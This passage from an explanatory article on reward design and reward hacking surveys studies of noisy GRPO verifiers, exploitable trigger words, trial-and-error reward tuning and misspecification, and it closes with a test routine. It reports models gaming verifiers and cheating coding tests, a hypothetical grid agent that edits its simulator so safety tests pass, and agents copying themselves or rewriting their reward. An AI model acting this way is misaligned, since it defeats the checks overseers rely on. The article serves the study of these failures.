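Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that noise only slows learning, so a model with noisy grades eventually catches up. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to confirm this. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes instead that uncorrected noise leads to a strictly worse policy. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the conflict to the training setup. The second paper's experiments had a fixed length and used a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With such a penalty, Rad and colleagues' equations also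 predict that the final result depends on the noise. Losses in the *Noise-corrected GRPO* experiments ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

Other studies found much smaller losses. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate.

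*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) examines how grading errors are arranged, using GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems. Flipping the results of a whole group of answers at once caused an average loss of no more than 1 point at noise rates up to 20%, and about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these losses, with a 95% interval at 20% noise that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

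Errors did more harm when they were spread across individual answers than when they affected whole groups. The best validation score was 0.900 without noise. At 10% noise, it was 0.891 with whole groups flipped, 0.864 with single answers flipped and 0.854 with single test results flipped. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it but leaves the sizes unchanged. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At p = 0.2, it is 60% of the correct size and still has the correct sign. Flipping single answers scrambles the comparisons within a group. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

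*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that most noise studies flip each grade independently. But real verifiers' errors are often correlated. For example, a checker that can't parse fractions rejects every answer that contains one.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

The formula also assumes that FP and FN stay constant during training. If a verifier accepts wrong answers that have some visible feature, the model can learn to produce that feature, which raises FP. Once FP reaches 1, every wrong answer passes and right answers no longer score higher than wrong ones.

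Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into an otherwise perfect verifier for sums with decimals. The table shows how often two trained models got a sum right at the first attempt:

| Verifier's error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
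| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models could work around the format error by writing their answers differently. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

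The two trigger words had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues explain the results by how often a trigger appears before training and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. Triggers that go with bad answers lead to collapse if they are common and tend to die out if they are rare.

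A verifier's initial error rate poorly predicts how well the trained models will do. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first than when it accepted them on both sides, yet the trained models did worse. The courier's designer would have the same problem with a camera that passes every box that looks undamaged. If the robot drives slowly at first, the camera makes almost no mistakes, but it makes many more as the robot learns to drive fast.

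Verifiers can fail in the same way without being deliberately broken. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that, after training against a language-model judge, produced only the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the validation score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's reward rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the validation score reached 0.871.

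A flawed verifier doesn't always lead to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied ordinary programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps in the tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems, and that the false positives did not spread over 800 steps.

A reward can also accurately measure something other than the intended goal. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems with a reward for format alone. The model used the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy rose only about a third as much as with a reward for correct answers.

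### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the claim that this kind of training tolerates bad data. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, they re-examined a maths dataset whose answers earlier researchers had treated as all wrong, and found that at least 16% were right. After they removed those, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded for format alone. Averaged over several maths tests, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%.

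The wrong keys came from the mistakes of the same model that Zhu and Kang then trained, so the errors were not random, and the verifier rewarded mistakes that the model was already inclined to make. Human errors did similar damage. In a sample of 600 questions about databases, Zhu and Kang corrected 372 reference answers. Models trained on the uncorrected sample were 5% to 12% less accurate.

It is still unclear why random rewards can improve a model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised one Qwen maths model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, although the formula predicts no improvement from random rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the training algorithm's limit on the size of updates amplified behaviours the Qwen model already had. Another is that the test problems were in its training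 data, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for a Llama model.

### Correcting the grades

If the error rates are constant and known, the designer can undo them on average by replacing each grade r with

(r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN).

The corrected grade has an expected value of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Corrected grades vary more as the correction's denominator shrinks, so learning needs more data. In GRPO, normalising within the group cancels the correction, so engineers have to adjust the advantages afterwards. Gupta and Joshi report that correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a plain rule-based reward in one study with real verifiers. Such a correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even with the true error rates, because those errors depend on the question and the answer.

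Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to improve the runs that had stalled below their potential. Preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step, and in most cases the models kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

Another approach is to train the judge on the outputs that fool it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. A new search still found short strings that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

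## Testing the trained agent and revising the reward

As with a grader's mistakes, designers often discover the flaws in a hand-written reward only when a trained agent exploits them. Most designers therefore write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, then adjust the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had refined their latest reward function by trial and error.

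Revising the reward after testing fixes some mistakes and introduces others. In the survey, 7 practitioners had changed the reward to close a loophole, but 13 had changed it because the agent had stopped improving. Changing the reward to help a stuck agent alters the task to suit one attempt at solving it. Knox and colleagues warn that the resulting function may work only under the test conditions. They suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they tested, which would change those conditions.

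The loop can also mislead researchers who compare algorithms. If they tuned the reward with one algorithm, that algorithm has an advantage. If they remove one of its components and the agent does worse, the component may be useful, or the reward may have been tuned to it.

### Rewards that suit only one setup

Booth and colleagues measured how much a reward function's success depends on the rest of the setup. They used Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water game in which Muslimani and colleagues later tested their alignment score. Food is in one corner of a small grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

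A reward function for this game is a list of four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Written this way, the game's score is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such lists, ranked the lists by the agents' scores, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They used 107 lists for other algorithms, which train neural networks and take longer. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

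| What changed | Reward functions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount, from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, from PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, from PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, from PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

Ignoring ties, an agreement of 0.07 means that if one reward function beats another at a discount of 0.99, it has only about a 54% chance of beating it at 0.8. The list [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] kept agents fed for about 47 of the 200 steps at a discount of 0.8, but only about 6 at 0.99.

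Some of this disagreement has other causes. Changing the discount can change which policy is best, and random variation between training runs lowers any correlation. One list initially seemed to keep DDQN agents fed for 46 steps per episode and A2C agents for almost none. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 28 and 3, still a large gap. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 lists was the plain score.

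### How experts write rewards

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain score, yet 97% of participants added shaping. They tried about four reward functions each.

The researchers counted a reward function as valid if its best policy scored as well as the best policy under the plain score. Of the 30 functions, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. So more than half of the experts had specified the wrong task, even though the game's reward function needs only four numbers.

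Most of these errors came from judging each state separately, although the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. In this study, 83% of experts ranked the states from best to worst, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant reasoned that being both hungry and thirsty is worst, being neither is best, and thirst is worse than hunger, and submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible.

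When the food is nine steps away, the agent earns more by staying at the water. It has only a 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% chance of reaching the food before becoming thirsty. Even if it does, it earns about 2.7 points on the way and 10 while eating, then loses 9 walking back thirsty, for a total of about 4 points in 28 steps. Staying at the water earns 0.3 points on most steps, which adds up to more than 4 over the same period.

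Many participants also discarded a better reward function. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's early attempt kept DDQN agents fed for about 28 steps per episode, while the function they submitted did so for only 0.2. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but their test makes it easy to find. An expert who rejected three functions is tested on nine combinations of function and algorithm, and a much better result on any one of them counts as overfitting. None of the nine uses the settings the expert chose.

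### When a revision is legitimate

Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for changing a reward function after watching an agent. A designer who has learned something about which outcomes matter may change the reward, but only to reflect what they learned. The designer may also adjust shaping, because shaping is part of the method for solving the task and doesn't define it.

For the courier, adding +4 for a late delivery is legitimate if the designer has realised that recipients still want late parcels. If the robot refuses to leave its parking space, the designer should change the training rather than cut the collision penalty from 99,990 to 50, because collisions are as harmful as before.

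To keep the two kinds of change apart, Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Knox likewise recommends evaluating agents without a discount in tasks that end, even if the algorithm needs one. The courier's 20-step delivery then has a return of 8 instead of 6.4. A parked robot would lose points without limit, so the evaluation also needs a time limit.

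Better tools help, but the work is still slow. In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, 82% of participants preferred having the alignment score to seeing the reward functions alone. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners who used the same score while writing rewards for a simulated moon lander still went through 40 iterations.

### What happens as agents become more capable

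A reward function that passes its tests may fail once a better agent trains on it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them on the true reward.

| Flaw | Example | Cases | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell suddenly |
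|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed near the junction only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, the network controlled cars joining a motorway, and the flawed reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop on the slip road so that cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down. For example, if ten cars drive at 25 metres per second while an eleventh stands still, the average is 22.7. If the eleventh merges and all eleven drive at 20, the average is 20. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

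Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of behaviour a phase transition. It is dangerous because it is hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. The two rewards were also positively correlated in most of the tasks, so a positive correlation in early tests is weak evidence of safety.

The nine cases don't show how often ordinary rewards fail, since the researchers chose the flaws. Whether some cases are failures also depends on whose interests count. Larger networks gave patients more insulin, which reduced their medical risk but raised the total cost. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who struggles to pay.

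A larger network is only one way to improve an agent. In the video game, under-penalising jerky movement did no harm as networks grew, but it lowered the true reward when training ran longer. More precise controls in the traffic simulation and more infection testing in the pandemic simulation also tended to lower the true reward.

Later studies of language models give a more mixed picture. *SpecBench* (2026) found a gap between coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests, which was smaller for stronger models but never zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend over time in how often coding models cheat, though the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited the reward less, but the largest still did so at a rate of 11.9% when trained with the improved reward.

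Comparisons between finished models differ from Pan and colleagues' experiments because stronger models may also have been trained better. A flawed reward still does harm within a single training run. When models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) began to cheat, their true reward levelled off in two cases and fell in two others. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that training on the visible reward reliably raised that reward but did not improve performance on hidden safety goals, and sometimes made it worse.

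### Why a simpler reward is rarely safe

Every practical reward function simplifies what its designer cares about. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a simplification is completely safe. They call a pair of rewards hackable if one policy has a higher return than another under the first reward but a lower return under the second. If no such policies exist, increasing the simplified return can never lower the true return.

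In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, the pair of rewards (the owner's and the robot's) is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic than both other rooms, while the owner would prefer the reverse. If the robot's reward covers the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, at least while the robot follows fixed plans. Leaving out the kitchen can then make two plans tie in the robot's reward when the owner prefers one of them, but it can't make the robot prefer the plan the owner likes less.

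Random policies break this guarantee. Suppose the robot cleans the whole house with probability 5/12 and otherwise does nothing:

| Policy | Simplified return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the bedroom | 1 | 1 |
| Clean everything with probability 5/12 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The simplified reward ranks cleaning only the bedroom above the gamble, a 5/12 chance of cleaning everything, while the true reward reverses that order. Cleaning only the bedroom is as good as a 1/3 chance of cleaning everything under the true reward, and a 1/2 chance under the simplified one. Any probability between 1/3 and 1/2 reverses the order, and 5/12 is the midpoint, which comes from the general proof. To rule out such reversals for every policy, both rewards must rank all policies identically.

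Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite MDP, when policies can be random, a simplified reward is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Restricting the comparison to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't change this. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable reward outside these two cases, but it isn't necessarily a simpler version of the true one.

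The theorem shows that a harmful change is possible, but not that training will find one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it treats a policy with a low simplified return and a very high true return as a problem. Training is very unlikely to produce such a policy by accident, just as an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

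*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a simplified reward that correlates with the true one under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if training on the simplified reward produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. For the courier, the base policy could be an ordinary route planner. If the trained robot delivers fewer parcels or has more collisions than the planner, that is a reason to stop, whatever its return on the simplified reward.

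### A test routine

No realistic simplification comes with a guarantee, so the designer has to test what each agent does. Most of the eight checks for driving rewards require only the reward function and some imagined runs, so the designer can do them before training. The search for learned loopholes and the rest of the routine require a trained agent.

The designer should first decide how to score outcomes, separately from the reward. For the courier, the score could be an unweighted record of on-time deliveries, late deliveries, collisions, breakages and energy use. Some of this record should come from a source that the reward doesn't use, such as a person who opens a sample of parcels. Otherwise both the reward and the test would miss a broken vase in an undamaged box.

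Next, the designer plots three curves over training: the outcome score, the true return (the return under the reward that defines the task) and the return with shaping added.

| Outcome score | True return | Shaped return | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Low | Rising | The shaping |
| Poor | Rising | Rising | The reward that defines the task |
| Poor | Low | Low | The learning algorithm, or a lack of guidance |

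The courier that shuttled outside the door belongs in the top row, with a true return of −10 and a shaped return of 48.5. Knox and colleagues found that most of the driving papers that used shaping reported other performance measures but not the return. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor learning.

To find loopholes, the designer can show people pairs of the runs with the highest returns. If people dislike a run, Knox and colleagues suggest editing it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then calculating the returns of the original and edited versions. The reward probably has a loophole if the original's return is higher, while the agent has more to learn if the edited version's is. The search should include gambles, since a reward function can rank single runs correctly and still favour a policy that collides far too often.

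Then the designer repeats the tests with more training steps, a larger network, finer controls, better sensors and at least one other algorithm. The designer should also test the agent in new buildings, because some of the experts' rewards worked only in the easy layouts. If a larger network suddenly behaves differently, the designer should compare outcomes before accepting its higher return as an improvement. When rewards fluctuate for no visible reason, the designer should test for hidden variables before changing the reward weights.

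Automatic detectors can help with this, but they are unreliable. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. On at least one task, every detector had less than a 60% chance of rating a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

Measuring rare failures takes many tests. If the highest acceptable collision rate is one in 10,000 trips, the designer needs about 30,000 trips without a collision to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. Most of those trips would have to be in simulation, which introduces its own errors.

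In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that no amount of patching the reward is enough for extremely capable agents. In their example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

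They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe reward based on outcomes would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for the flawed reward, and the courier is far less capable than that. Under the same conditions, however, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

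### A good reward can train the wrong aim

Even a perfect reward function may not produce an agent with the intended aim. Knox's slides define outer alignment as giving the learning algorithm the right problem, and explain that the algorithm may still find the wrong solution.

Suppose every destination in the courier's training buildings has a mat outside the door. A robot that follows room numbers and a robot that heads for the nearest mat could earn the same return in training, so the reward wouldn't favour either one. In a new building with mats outside other doors, the second robot delivers to the wrong rooms. The reward function would correctly give no reward for these deliveries, but training has ended, so this wouldn't change the robot's behaviour. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

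The test routine can distinguish this failure from reward hacking. A robot that exploits a loophole has a high return but poor outcomes, while the robot that follows mats has both a low return and poor outcomes in the new building. The remedy is to separately vary the features that always appeared together in training. Changing the reward weights would not help.

The argument is more worrying for agents that plan far ahead. Such an agent typically chooses between plans using a learned estimate of their value, and the reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has acted. If the plan is to copy itself to an outside computer or to rewrite its own reward function, the correction comes too late. Similarly, many people refuse an addictive drug that they would find intensely rewarding, because taking it conflicts with what they have learned to value.

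### Should reward design be its own field?

Some alignment researchers argue that reward function design deserves to be a research field. The reward function is a small part of an agent's code but has a large effect on its behaviour. If AlphaZero's designers had swapped the rewards for winning and losing, the same program would have become very good at losing. Yet textbooks are almost entirely about how to maximise a reward, with little on what the reward should be.

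The same researchers expect future agents to rely on reinforcement learning much more than early chatbots did, and they say that nobody knows a reward function that would make a very capable agent care about people. For example, a penalty for lying applies in practice only when someone detects the lie, so an agent may learn to hide its lies better.

One suggestion is to study the human brain, whose innate drives lead at least some people to be kind when nobody is watching. People can feel distress just from thinking about a friend suffering far away. A reward function that worked this way would have to respond to the agent's thoughts as well as its actions.

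Some reply that the field already exists in work that infers people's goals from their behaviour or treats a written reward as evidence of those goals. Supporters of a new field answer that these methods don't solve some hard problems, such as identifying which part of a learned model of the world represents a person. Another proposal is to have software search through many reward functions in simulated societies and keep those that produce cooperative agents. This can work only if the search includes a good reward function, and agents that behave well in the simulation may not do so outside it. The comparison with the brain is also disputable because neuroscientists disagree about how much the brain relies on reinforcement learning.

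Other researchers doubt that better rewards are the right goal. Skalse and colleagues suggest that alternatives to maximising a reward, such as imitating people or working within constraints, may be more promising. In his slides, Knox quotes a proposal to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over the long term. Under the proposal, rigorous technical work would have to come before any permission to build them, and Knox sees reward design as part of that work. He wants to find out where reward design can cause dangerous behaviour, fix it where possible, and otherwise identify the tasks where nobody should use it.
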